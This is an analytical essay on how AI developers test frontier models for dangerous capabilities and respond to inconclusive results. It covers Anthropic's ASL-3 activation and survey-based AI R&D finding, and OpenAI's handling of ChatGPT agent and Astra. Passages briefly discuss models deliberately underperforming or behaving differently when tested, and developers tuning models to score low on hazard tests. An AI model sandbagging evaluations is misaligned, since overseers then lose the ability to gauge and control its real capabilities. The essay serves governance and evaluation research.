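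A developer can't publish everything in a plan for testing biological weapons skills. Carro and colleagues allow evaluators to register a plan privately, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving sensitive details to an independent body that can vouch for them. A developer could also publish only a cryptographic hash of the plan before testing. The hash is a short code computed from the file, and it changes if anyone edits the file. The developer could later show the full plan to an assessor, who could confirm that it was the same document. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) used a hash to lock its prompts, pass marks and scoring scripts.

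These methods can prove that a plan existed by a certain date, but not that the plan is good. The evidence that these methods change findings about dangerous abilities is also indirect, because the experiments by Vaccaro and by Thomas and colleagues concerned ordinary research claims.

### How fixed procedures fail

A test saturates when models do so well on it that it no longer distinguishes between them. If a developer is using the test to rule out an ability, a high score can't do that, so saturation leads to a false alarm that is inconvenient but fairly safe.

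Saturation is more dangerous when a developer compares a new model with an older one that it considers safe. OpenAI gave o3 a virology test in which the model had to pick one correct answer, and it scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later used a harder format that required the model to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores on the easier format may have reached their ceiling. A rule that required further study only if o3 beat o1 on the easier format would have missed the improvement.

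By February 2026, Anthropic found it increasingly difficult to confidently rule out that its models had reached one of its AI research thresholds. It said that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. These assessments included the staff survey for Claude Opus 4.6.

Fixed tests can also miss new threats. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that learns to operate a computer or reason at greater length, which may warrant a separate assessment even if its scores on the old benchmarks are unremarkable. In its earlier policy, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Anthropic separately listed potentially serious capabilities for which it set no thresholds because it did not yet know where they should be.

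A plan can leave room for surprises by giving experts a week to explore the model without a script. This could bring back the discretion the plan was supposed to remove. One solution is to let worrying findings from the exploration trigger more tests, without letting reassuring findings cancel a bad result.

Developers may also train their models to get the test results they want. McCaslin and colleagues note that companies have tested several variants of a model to do well on particular benchmarks of general ability. When a test measures dangerous abilities, developers may be tempted to aim for a low score instead. A developer could remove the tested topics from its training data but leave in closely related ones, perhaps sincerely believing that this made the model safer. Having an outside body keep test tasks secret would help, because the developer would not know exactly what to remove.

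Finally, a model may behave differently when it is being tested. The Frontier Model Forum lists deliberate underperformance among the possible causes of a low score that developers should check for. A written procedure doesn't solve this problem and could make it worse if developers reuse recognisable tests. The calculation behind the 59 attempts assumes that each attempt reflects what the model can do. If that assumption is wrong, even 299 clean attempts might be very weak evidence.

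### Anthropic's first year under a fixed rule

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed the first version of its policy and listed four shortfalls.

| What happened | What Anthropic did about it |
|---|---|
| It finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline | Extended the interval to six months |
| It replaced the tasks named in the policy for testing autonomy | Clarified the policy |
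| Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques | Began tracking such gaps systematically |
| Tests in one area were not designed to establish the required safety buffer, a margin for a sixfold increase in scale | Noted in the new policy that its methods couldn't give confident predictions of this kind |

Anthropic concluded that all four had posed minimal risk. This seems right for the missed deadline. Anthropic said the three-day delay gave staff time to improve their elicitation, so a strict rule would have produced worse tests.

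The policy described the replaced tasks as placeholders, and Anthropic believed that the new ones better measured whether a model could do work that takes an expert two to eight hours. It may well have been right. But a developer that wanted an easier test would give the same explanation, and readers would need to see the results on both sets of tasks to judge which was the real reason.

The weak elicitation is more worrying. The missing techniques included asking a model to reason step by step and generating several answers and choosing the best. If UK AISI's estimate is roughly right, good elicitation can improve a model's performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, so weak elicitation could use up most or all of a sixfold buffer. Anthropic also had not shown that it had this buffer in every area. It thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models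 was low, and its tests did use other techniques, so the loss may have been small. Still, the weak elicitation and the unproven buffer could have compounded each other.

The least important failure, missing a deadline by three days, was also the easiest to detect. Nobody can say as precisely when elicitation becomes inadequate, so a developer that wants to look compliant may put more effort into meeting deadlines than into eliciting its models' full capabilities.

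Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of compliance. The need for better tracking is hard to dispute. More flexibility is reasonable for the deadline, but the elicitation problem calls for a more specific rule, such as a list of techniques that evaluators must try before they can report a low score. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the list of its breaches, which it could identify only because it had written down its rules.

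### Changing the plan in the open

A procedure fixed in advance can still be changed in response to these failures. A developer can issue new versions, and when it has to depart from a plan, it can record the date and the reason. Vaccaro accepts departures if researchers disclose and justify them, and Carro and colleagues expect evaluators to return to earlier steps as they learn more.

A developer can also plan for some changes in advance. Vaccaro gives the example of a pilot study in which the researchers switch to harder questions from a backup set if accuracy is above 90%. A developer could handle saturation in the same way, as long as it chose the backup questions before it saw the scores. UK AISI has described a similar way to decide how deeply to test. Worrying results from quick automated tests lead to one or two weeks of manual work, and then to several weeks of expert testing if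 necessary.

Anthropic already keeps a public log of changes to its policy, usually with a marked-up copy showing the new wording. It explains some changes more fully than others. In April 2026, it explained that readers had been unsure whether "doubling the rate of progress" in its AI research threshold referred to AI capabilities or to researchers' productivity, and that it meant capabilities. In May, it said only that a revised threshold for chemical and biological weapons would "better track the threat model of concern", a reason that could justify almost any change.

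A dated reason for changing the plan isn't enough, because people who want a particular conclusion can usually find a respectable reason for it. In the physics study, the researchers' rule was to keep a flawed plan on record, unedited, as the reference for any experiment they had run under it. A developer could do the same and report its findings under both the old plan and the new one, so that readers can still see the original result.

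The developer would then need a rule for cases where the old and new tests disagree. Suppose each test has an independent 20% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. The chance of a wrong clearance is 36% if passing either test is enough and 4% if the model has to pass both, though requiring both will also fail more safe models. The developer could relax the requirement to pass both for the next model, once it has had time to justify the new test without a particular release at stake.

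Requiring a model to pass both the old and new tests doesn't work when the old test has saturated, because no capable model could pass it. Dropping the old test may be the right decision, but the developer would be dropping it just as it was about to produce an unwelcome result. Unless the developer had already filed a harder replacement, it has no valid way to rule out the risk and needs a rule for what to assume in the meantime.

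## Default rules for results that settle nothing

A default rule sets in advance what a developer will assume if its test results are inconclusive. Anthropic's 2025 policy included such a rule. If the company could not show that a model was far enough below a capability threshold, it would "act as though the model has surpassed" the threshold and add the corresponding safeguards.

The burden of proof then falls on whoever wants lighter safeguards. Anthropic's staff had to argue that they had found the most likely routes to harm, that tests gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and that a realistic attacker could not get much better performance from it than the testers had. They also had to forecast how much the results might improve before the next round of tests. If the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer didn't find the case good enough, the company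 had to act as though the model was over the threshold.

Suppose instead that 18 of 60 volunteers in the hypothetical biology trial had succeeded without the model and 23 of 60 had succeeded with it. The measured difference is about 8 points, so under the 15-point rule the model has not crossed the threshold. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about −9 to 25 points, so a company that must rule out a 15-point effect would have to add the safeguards. With groups this small, even a measured difference of zero wouldn't rule out a 15-point effect, because the interval would still reach about 16 points.

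This gives a developer that wants lighter safeguards a reason to run a bigger trial. It does not protect against weak elicitation, which can produce a low score with a narrow interval around it.

The rule also separates the estimate from the response. The evaluator can report "somewhere between −9 and 25 points" and stop there. The company still puts strong safeguards in place, without anyone having to sign a statement that the model is dangerous. People probably find it easier to admit that they don't know than to announce that their employer has built something that could help make a weapon.

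Someone still has to decide what counts as ruling out an ability. Nobody can do so with complete certainty, and Anthropic asked for "strong evidence" without specifying a level of confidence. Much of the discretion that used to go into deciding whether a model is dangerous can therefore move into deciding whether an ability has been ruled out.

### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 safeguards. It had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold for those safeguards, but said that it could no longer rule this out. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some substitute tests for weapons work, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers also said that its behavior was qualitatively different from that of any model they had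 tried. Anthropic released a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, under its ordinary safeguards because that model's improvements were more modest. At least one critic doubted that the evidence was good enough to rule out the threshold for Sonnet 4 either.

The new safeguards included classifiers that blocked a narrow range of answers, at first only those about biological weapons. Anthropic expected the classifiers to moderately increase its computing costs and to block some legitimate questions. The safeguards also included more than 100 security controls, one of which limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the model's weights.

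This was an easy test of the rule. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had decided to put the stronger safeguards on its next leading model whether or not it had established a need for them, so they were nearly ready when the worrying results arrived. The case can't show what the company would have done if the safeguards had been years away.

A reader's comment on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* suggested that a company might avoid its promises about models that reach a threshold by only ever treating its models as if they had reached it, without concluding that they have. Anthropic's wording mostly prevents this, since treating a model as if it had crossed the threshold should include keeping any promises that depend on crossing it. A developer with looser wording could use this loophole.

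### A change to the security standard

On 14 May 2025, eight days before activating its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers they had to withstand. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. Anthropic now excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated insiders", which it defined by access rather than skill, as people who had, or could request, access to systems that process model weights.

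Anthropic called this a "minor revision". Critics thought the change might be large, because outsiders don't know how many employees can get such access. They also pointed out that criminals often break into companies by taking over an employee's account. If Anthropic's security can't withstand a misused account, it may not withstand the criminal gangs that the standard still covers. Another critic complained that the excluded group seemed to include people who didn't work for Anthropic.

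According to one of these critics, Anthropic's justification was that stolen weights add little to the danger from amateur weapon makers. That argument is reasonable for this threshold, although someone who stole the model for other reasons could still let it spread. The safeguards also included some protection against insiders, since employees needed a second person's approval to access the weights.

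The timing led critics to suspect that Anthropic's security fell short of the old standard when the company concluded that it needed ASL-3. This evidence is circumstantial, and Anthropic may have had temporary measures in place.

Whatever the reason, Anthropic changed the safeguard standard and left its risk estimate for Claude Opus 4 unchanged. A default rule can protect an estimate from pressure without protecting the choice of safeguards. Under the proposal to confine discretion to safeguards, executives could legitimately decide to defend against fewer attackers. But Anthropic had promised a named standard in advance, and it changed what the standard required while keeping the name. People who heard only that the company had activated ASL-3 could not have known that it had just weakened the standard. Anthropic did publish a marked-up copy of the change, which let critics see exactly what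 it had removed. A developer could avoid such suspicion by freezing its safeguard standards, as well as its tests, during an assessment.

### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has no general rule like Anthropic's. Its closest equivalent applies to models that may be underperforming on purpose. If OpenAI can't overcome this with better elicitation, it can use a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

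In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks for a user. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company said it would treat the release as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, although it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

The evidence was mixed. On one difficult biology benchmark, the agent answered four of ten questions and OpenAI's earlier model o3 answered 1.5, according to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*. With only ten questions, much of that difference could be luck. *ChatGPT Agent*, an outside review, judged that the agent performed about as well as o3 and similar models.

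Lacking definitive evidence of danger is also different from being unable to rule danger out. A company without definitive evidence could think a model was 5% or 90% likely to be dangerous. OpenAI's wording explains its response but gives readers little idea of how likely the company thinks danger is.

OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, ran classifiers on all its traffic and monitored its reasoning. *Risky Business*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, praised the company for acting without definitive evidence. But OpenAI's framework also requires stronger security for a High model, and the outside review complained that OpenAI hadn't said whether it claimed to have this. As with Anthropic's amendment, outsiders could more easily learn that the company had adopted the response than check what it contained.

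### Astra

Astra was a harder test because the response to a Critical model is much more demanding. On the night of 6 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical abilities in cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and limited network access. It also began monitoring everything Astra did with tools inside the company. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. On 18 August, it said that a significant number of Astra tasks were still on hold. The two-week pause in training was a response to the earlier break-in at another company, Hugging Face, so it shouldn't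 be counted as a delay caused by the default.

OpenAI did not fully treat Astra as Critical, which would have meant halting development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported a slowdown, and some training and testing continued under the new controls. OpenAI could argue that the halt applied only after a formal finding, or that its new controls supplied the missing safeguard standard. Either way, its response when it could not rule out that Astra had crossed the threshold was milder than the one its framework prescribes for a model that has crossed it.

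OpenAI formally found that Astra was Critical on 1 September, the same day it declared its safeguards ready. The 25-day interval gave the company time to gather evidence and improve its protections, but OpenAI made the finding only once a Critical finding no longer required a halt. This may have been a coincidence, since the company needed time to run the tests. Still, a developer could use "cannot rule out" to postpone a finding until it would no longer require a halt.

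OpenAI released the model two days later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes monitoring of all outside use of the model with tools. The company limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that ordinary users could use Astra to review code for flaws but not to write attacks. OpenAI warned that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt harmless tasks, including some unrelated to security. It also acknowledged that the limits would prevent some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

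OpenAI resolved its uncertainty about Astra in less than a month, whereas Anthropic had not resolved its uncertainty about Claude Opus 4 after nine months. Much of the difference is probably due to the subject, which was cybersecurity for Astra and biology for Claude Opus 4. A tester can find out in an afternoon whether an attack on a browser works, but nobody can safely run the equivalent experiment with a biological weapon. A default rule is therefore likely to be a short-term measure in cybersecurity and may last for years in biology.

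### Comparing two defaults

To see what a developer gains and loses by changing its default, suppose developers test 100 models, 10 dangerous and 90 harmless.

| Test result | Dangerous models | Harmless models |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the ability | 4 | 2 |
| Unclear | 5 | 30 |
| Shows no ability | 1 | 58 |

A miss is a dangerous model that goes without strong safeguards, and a false alarm is a harmless model that gets them.

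| Default for unclear results | Misses | False alarms | Models with strong safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the ability is absent | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Assume the ability is present | 1 | 32 | 41 |

Assuming that unclear models have the ability prevents five misses and causes 30 more false alarms. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the costs. In the two-bar model, a miss costs society 1,000 and safeguards cost it 20 per AI model, so protecting the 35 unclear models costs 700 and prevents 5,000 in harm. The firms pay 350 of that cost and avoid 500 of the harm, so the cautious default is in their interest too.

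The cautious default still misses one dangerous model, because that model's test result was clear but falsely reassuring. A default rule applies only when results are unclear, so it can't correct this kind of error.

### When the response is a pause

Now suppose the only adequate response is a long pause, which costs society 200 per model. Pausing all 35 unclear models costs 7,000 and prevents 5,000 in harm, so the cautious default costs society more than it saves. If each pause costs the firm 60, the firms together lose 2,100 to avoid a loss of 500, so they would have a strong incentive to reclassify models from "unclear" to "shows no ability".

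Anthropic faced something similar under its 2025 policy, because the same default applied at the next level up, where it could not achieve the required security. It could avoid a pause only by ruling out that a model needed that level, which helps explain the pressure Holden Karnofsky described.

Competition adds to the strain. A week after OpenAI's announcement about Astra, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) treated OpenAI's caution as a concession, and investors and customers might see it that way too.

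A developer could write down an intermediate response for unclear results. Suppose that stricter isolation, monitoring and limited access cost society 40 per model and prevent 80% of the harm. Applying them to the 35 unclear models costs 1,400 and prevents 4,000 in harm, while the pause cost more than it saved. OpenAI did something close to this in August, but it chose its response after seeing the results. If it had published the response beforehand, outsiders could have checked whether it followed through. A pause would again be the better choice if the possible harm were ten times greater, so the intermediate response is not always enough.

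### Whether anyone keeps looking

Once the safeguards are in place, the developer has less reason to find out whether it needs them. A further trial makes a difference only if it shows that the model is harmless, in which case the developer can remove the safeguards and save money. Suppose the trial costs the developer 3, the safeguards cost it 10, and the trial has a one in five chance of clearing the model. The developer's expected saving is only 2, which is less than the cost of the trial, so it doesn't run the trial. Society would save 20 if the safeguards were removed, so its expected saving is 4 and the trial would be worth running.

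Anthropic said in *Activating ASL3 protections* that it would continue to test Claude Opus 4 and might remove the safeguards if it found the model was below the threshold. It did keep testing, but by Karnofsky's account, even a randomised trial had not settled the question nine months later.

Anthropic had anticipated this. In a footnote to its 2025 policy, it warned of a "substantial period" in which a model might not be demonstrably close to a threshold but the company still couldn't rule out the risk. Karnofsky later called this the grey zone. The case shows that a developer can investigate seriously and remain uncertain, and that a temporary default then becomes normal. It doesn't show that precaution stopped the investigation.

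Keeping safeguards in place when test results are inconclusive is acceptable if the safeguards impose little burden, but the developer should still say what would lead it to remove them. Anthropic's announcement gave no test result that would justify removing the safeguards and no date for a decision. Chemical regulators had the same problem with defaults that nobody knew how to overturn. A developer could commit to publishing its evidence every six months, along with the result that would change its decision, so that observers could tell continuing uncertainty from neglect.

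### What observers learn from precaution

If companies repeat a precautionary statement for every new model and no disaster follows, readers may also reasonably start to treat it as boilerplate. A page archived by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks edits to company websites, shows that for GPT-5, OpenAI used the same sentence about lacking definitive evidence.

Others make the opposite mistake and treat precaution as a finding. According to the headline of a *Fortune* article (Nolan, 2025), OpenAI had warned that ChatGPT agent "has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development", though OpenAI had said it lacked definitive evidence of this.

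A company that strengthens its safeguards without saying why can leave observers with less information about risk. Of the 100 models, 41 get strong safeguards under the cautious default, and 9 of those (22%) are dangerous. An observer who knows only that a model got strong safeguards can't estimate its risk more precisely than 22%. If the company also gives its reason, the observer can distinguish the 6 models that showed the ability, of which 4 (67%) are dangerous, from the 35 with unclear results, of which 5 (14%) are dangerous.

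OpenAI distinguished between these two messages for Astra, saying in August that it could not rule out the ability and in September that the model had it. It was less careful with ChatGPT agent. In the system card, OpenAI said only that it would "treat" the release as High, but *GPT Agent Is Standing By* quotes Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, calling it the first model "we classified" as High. In the example, his wording would suggest a 67% chance of danger, while the system card's would suggest something closer to 14%.

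## A worked case: deciding whether Anthropic's models could automate AI research

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the job of a junior AI researcher. Its default rule still required it to treat the model as over the threshold unless it could make a good case otherwise. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold, mainly because 16 of its staff judged that it was.

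Anthropic introduced the AI R&D-4 threshold on 31 March 2025, when it separated its thresholds for AI research into two levels. A model would reach AI R&D-4, the lower level, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The upper level, AI R&D-5, concerned the overall pace of AI progress and was one of the two thresholds that worried Holden Karnofsky.

If a model crossed AI R&D-4, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most pressing risks from models pursuing goals their developers did not intend, and explained how Anthropic had reduced them. This is a lot of work, but much less than securing a model against state-level attackers.

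Anthropic was already doing something similar. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February, the day it announced its finding. Declaring the threshold crossed would therefore have placed fairly little extra burden on Anthropic. In the two-bar model, a firm in that position has only a weak motive to bias its estimate, but the evidence for Anthropic's finding was still thin.

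### Sixteen members of staff

Most of Anthropic's automated tests of autonomous work had saturated, so they could not rule out the ability. Anthropic relied on a staff survey instead. A developer with a strict rule-out procedure would have treated the model as over the threshold without seeking further evidence.

The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it carry out tasks). This was a sensible question to ask people who know both the model and the job, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, found several faults in how Anthropic asked it and used the answers.

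The lowest option in the survey was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 1% had to tick the same box as someone who put it at 45%, so 16 people could have ticked that box even if they all thought the chance was nearly 50%. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic nevertheless used the survey as its main evidence that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low.

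The survey's wording also favoured ruling out the next tier of safeguards. Anthropic named that tier in the title, "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", and told staff at the top of the survey that their answers were a main input on ruling it in or out. The crucial question was in a table about the abilities of a junior researcher "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR did not object to telling staff what the survey was for, but thought this heading might lead them to understate what the model could do. It rated the wording a minor issue and the answer scale a significant one.

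Five of the 16 people first gave an answer higher than "under 50%". Anthropic messaged those five directly to clarify what they meant, but not the other 11. It reported that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

In fact one of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may be true, but METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a no. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50%, four of them after a follow-up, and one did not say. METR expected Anthropic to correct the Risk Report.

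Some of the five probably misread the question. Some of the other 11 may have misread it in the opposite direction, but nobody asked them. When a company follows up only on the worrying answers, it can only reduce the number of them. The students in the saliva experiment made the same mistake.

METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. It called the selective follow-up a minor issue. People may still find it harder to defend a worrying answer to a colleague than to tick a box.

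### Why METR agreed with the conclusion

METR accepted that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the Risk Report.

Anthropic privately gave METR further evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes and its results on an index that combines many benchmarks. METR found this useful but not sufficient. It also relied on its own tests of the model, and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic could not have had the evidence from public use on 10 February, because it had only just released the model.

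The finding was therefore probably right, but Anthropic's published argument did not establish it. This matters more for later models than for Opus 4.6, because 16 people could have given the same answers about a later model that was slightly over the threshold.

METR had two objections that better wording would not have resolved. It doubted that staff could judge AI's effect on their own work, because its earlier randomised trial of software developers had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. It especially doubted that respondents who had spent little time with a model could predict what it would be able to do with better tools.

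The other objection was that Anthropic had asked the wrong question. An AI system might write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse all the results while people still chose the direction of the research. Such a system could enormously speed up AI progress without fully automating anybody's job, and much of the danger comes from that speedup.

### Two weeks later

On 24 February, 14 days after the finding, Anthropic replaced its whole policy. Version 3.0 had no threshold for automating an entry-level researcher. Its only threshold for AI research was close to the old AI R&D-5. A model would reach the new threshold if it could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

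The dates are weak evidence that anyone distorted the result for Opus 4.6. Anthropic had just said that ruling out AI R&D-4 was becoming increasingly difficult, so a suspicious reader could conclude that it dropped a threshold its next model was about to cross. But Karnofsky had been arguing for the rewrite since February 2025, and a company that planned to drop the threshold within two weeks had little to gain from distorting a finding about it.

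They are better evidence about the threshold itself. The better explanation for why Anthropic dropped AI R&D-4 is its other reason for the rewrite, that nobody can yet specify in advance which tests will be decisive. Its main reason, that a careful developer gains nothing by pausing while others carry on, does not explain the decision, because writing an affirmative case did not require a pause.

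A separate threshold in the July version of the policy serves part of the old threshold's purpose. It covers AI systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets and could plausibly carry out sabotage. Anthropic promises to describe these systems' abilities, tendencies and overall risk in its Risk Reports.

But from 24 February the policy no longer required anyone to say whether a model could do a junior researcher's job. Anthropic had previously had to give a dated answer to this fairly concrete question for each leading model, and outsiders lost that requirement just as the answer was becoming uncertain. Anthropic concedes in the July version that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with milder requirements, which is roughly what AI R&D-4 was.

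### What counts as doubling

Anthropic clarified on 2 April that "doubling" referred to AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. It said the clarification did not significantly change the policy's substance, but the two readings differ greatly, as an example in the July version helps to show.

Suppose that in a normal year a developer trains its models with 3 times as much computing power and makes its algorithms 3 times as efficient, which together make a ninefold increase in scale. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one year.

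Researchers would have to speed up even more than this, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, used a simple economic model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. In that model, with computing power held fixed, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the rate would take nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra put the necessary speed-up at four to nine times, or perhaps ten once the easiest ideas have gone.

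In the same model, doubling researchers' productivity would speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of about 1.4. Overall progress would speed up by a factor of only about 1.2, because half of it comes from computing power in this example. If the threshold refers to researchers' productivity, a company could cross it while its models improved only about a fifth faster than before.

This mattered in April because Anthropic staff had reported a fourfold gain in productivity from the company's Mythos model. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes that figure as very hard to believe if it means that staff worked as though everything they did took a quarter of the time. Anthropic would have had to argue that its staff had overstated the gain by more than a factor of two on the productivity reading, but it could accept their figure and still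 be below the threshold on the capabilities reading.

Anthropic's clarification probably matched what it had originally meant, since compressing two years of progress into one most naturally describes progress. But a reader who saw only the word "minor" would not have known how much depended on the clarification.

The July version sets out two ways to reach the threshold. Either Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or the pace of progress has doubled and AI's contribution to research is plausibly a substantial part of the reason. The pace must be double both what the company would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. Anthropic previously measured the doubling against an average for 2018–2024.

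The July version also changes the burden of proof. A model now crosses the AI research threshold only if "we determine" that it has. An unclear result no longer counts as crossing, except on the question of AI's contribution, where "plausible" is enough.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's second Risk Report, published soon afterward in mid-August and covering February to July, gave an unclear result. The company's best tests of research tasks had saturated, and it still rated the risk from automated research "low", but with noticeably less confidence, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). By then Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products and internal systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

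In the public version of the report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with a private version that METR also read. There, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

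The public statement accurately summarized Anthropic's best guess, but it left out how close the guess was to the threshold and how unsure the company was. A reader could reasonably have pictured a figure of 1.3.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, as Chan and Huamani reported in their Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

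These two judgments are compatible because a company sets an early warning threshold below the level of serious danger, so a model can cross it while the risk is still low. But a warning due in July loses much of its value if outsiders don't hear about it until November.

The August report is also a small test of Karnofsky's prediction that people will describe risk more candidly when a finding commits them to less. The new policy still attaches some promises to the threshold, including the two conditional ones about delay, but none is nearly as demanding as the old requirement to secure a model against states. Some evidence supports him. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was at first sceptical of such reports but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed a lot that it did not have to, some of it alarming. But Anthropic was more candid in private about the number that mattered most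 for this threshold.

The reason isn't obvious. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, but investors might welcome news that AI was speeding up its research. The company also said in its share filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Cotra noted. Anthropic may have wanted to keep the figure from competitors. Outsiders know about the gap only because Anthropic let METR compare the two versions.

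### How fast is twice as fast?

METR published a second document, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the same day. Its staff had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and had interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

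The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's estimates of how much faster the index has risen since October 2025.

| Analysis | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
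| Other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well. An assessor could therefore find a respectable analysis that put the figure below two or above it, whichever they wanted. Chemical regulators had the same problem with the nitrosamine.

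The choice of models has already changed the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that an earlier estimate of about 1.7 in one of Anthropic's system cards rose to about 1.9 once METR added recent models that Anthropic had used internally. Outsiders who saw only the released models could explain the data as a single jump followed by progress at the normal rate.

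Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, read it alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold. That may be right, but METR and the policy use different baselines. METR compared the past year with the period just before it, which may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. The policy calls for a comparison with the fastest extended stretch. If that stretch was 20% faster than METR's baseline, the main estimate falls from 1.9 to about 1.6.

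How much of the acceleration AI caused is a smaller obstacle. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. On a simple reading, 80% of a doubling means AI alone raised the pace by a factor of 1.8. The policy doesn't require AI to account for the whole doubling, so this part of the test seems to be met.

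Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Publishing it might not settle the matter, since METR said much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

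Anthropic's policy does not name the index it will use, the models it will include or the dates of its baseline. Naming them could make the question easier to answer without any new science. If Anthropic had done so in July, it and METR would have known whether the number was above two, even if they still disagreed about whether the index was any good.

### Running the survey again

Suppose Anthropic had written a plan for the Opus 4.6 survey before anyone answered it. The plan below combines several of METR's recommendations with the kind of rules preregistration calls for. The numbers are invented.

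| Fault in February | What the plan would require | Would it have cured the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| One box for every chance below 50% | Respondents give a percentage, and a rule-out needs nine in ten of them to answer below 5% | Yes |
| Title and heading that pointed towards a rule-out | A neutral title, and wording that somebody outside the team has checked | Mostly |
| Follow-up only for worrying answers | The same clarification for everyone, with first answers kept on record | Yes |
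| A missing answer counted as a "no" | A missing answer counts against a rule-out | Yes |
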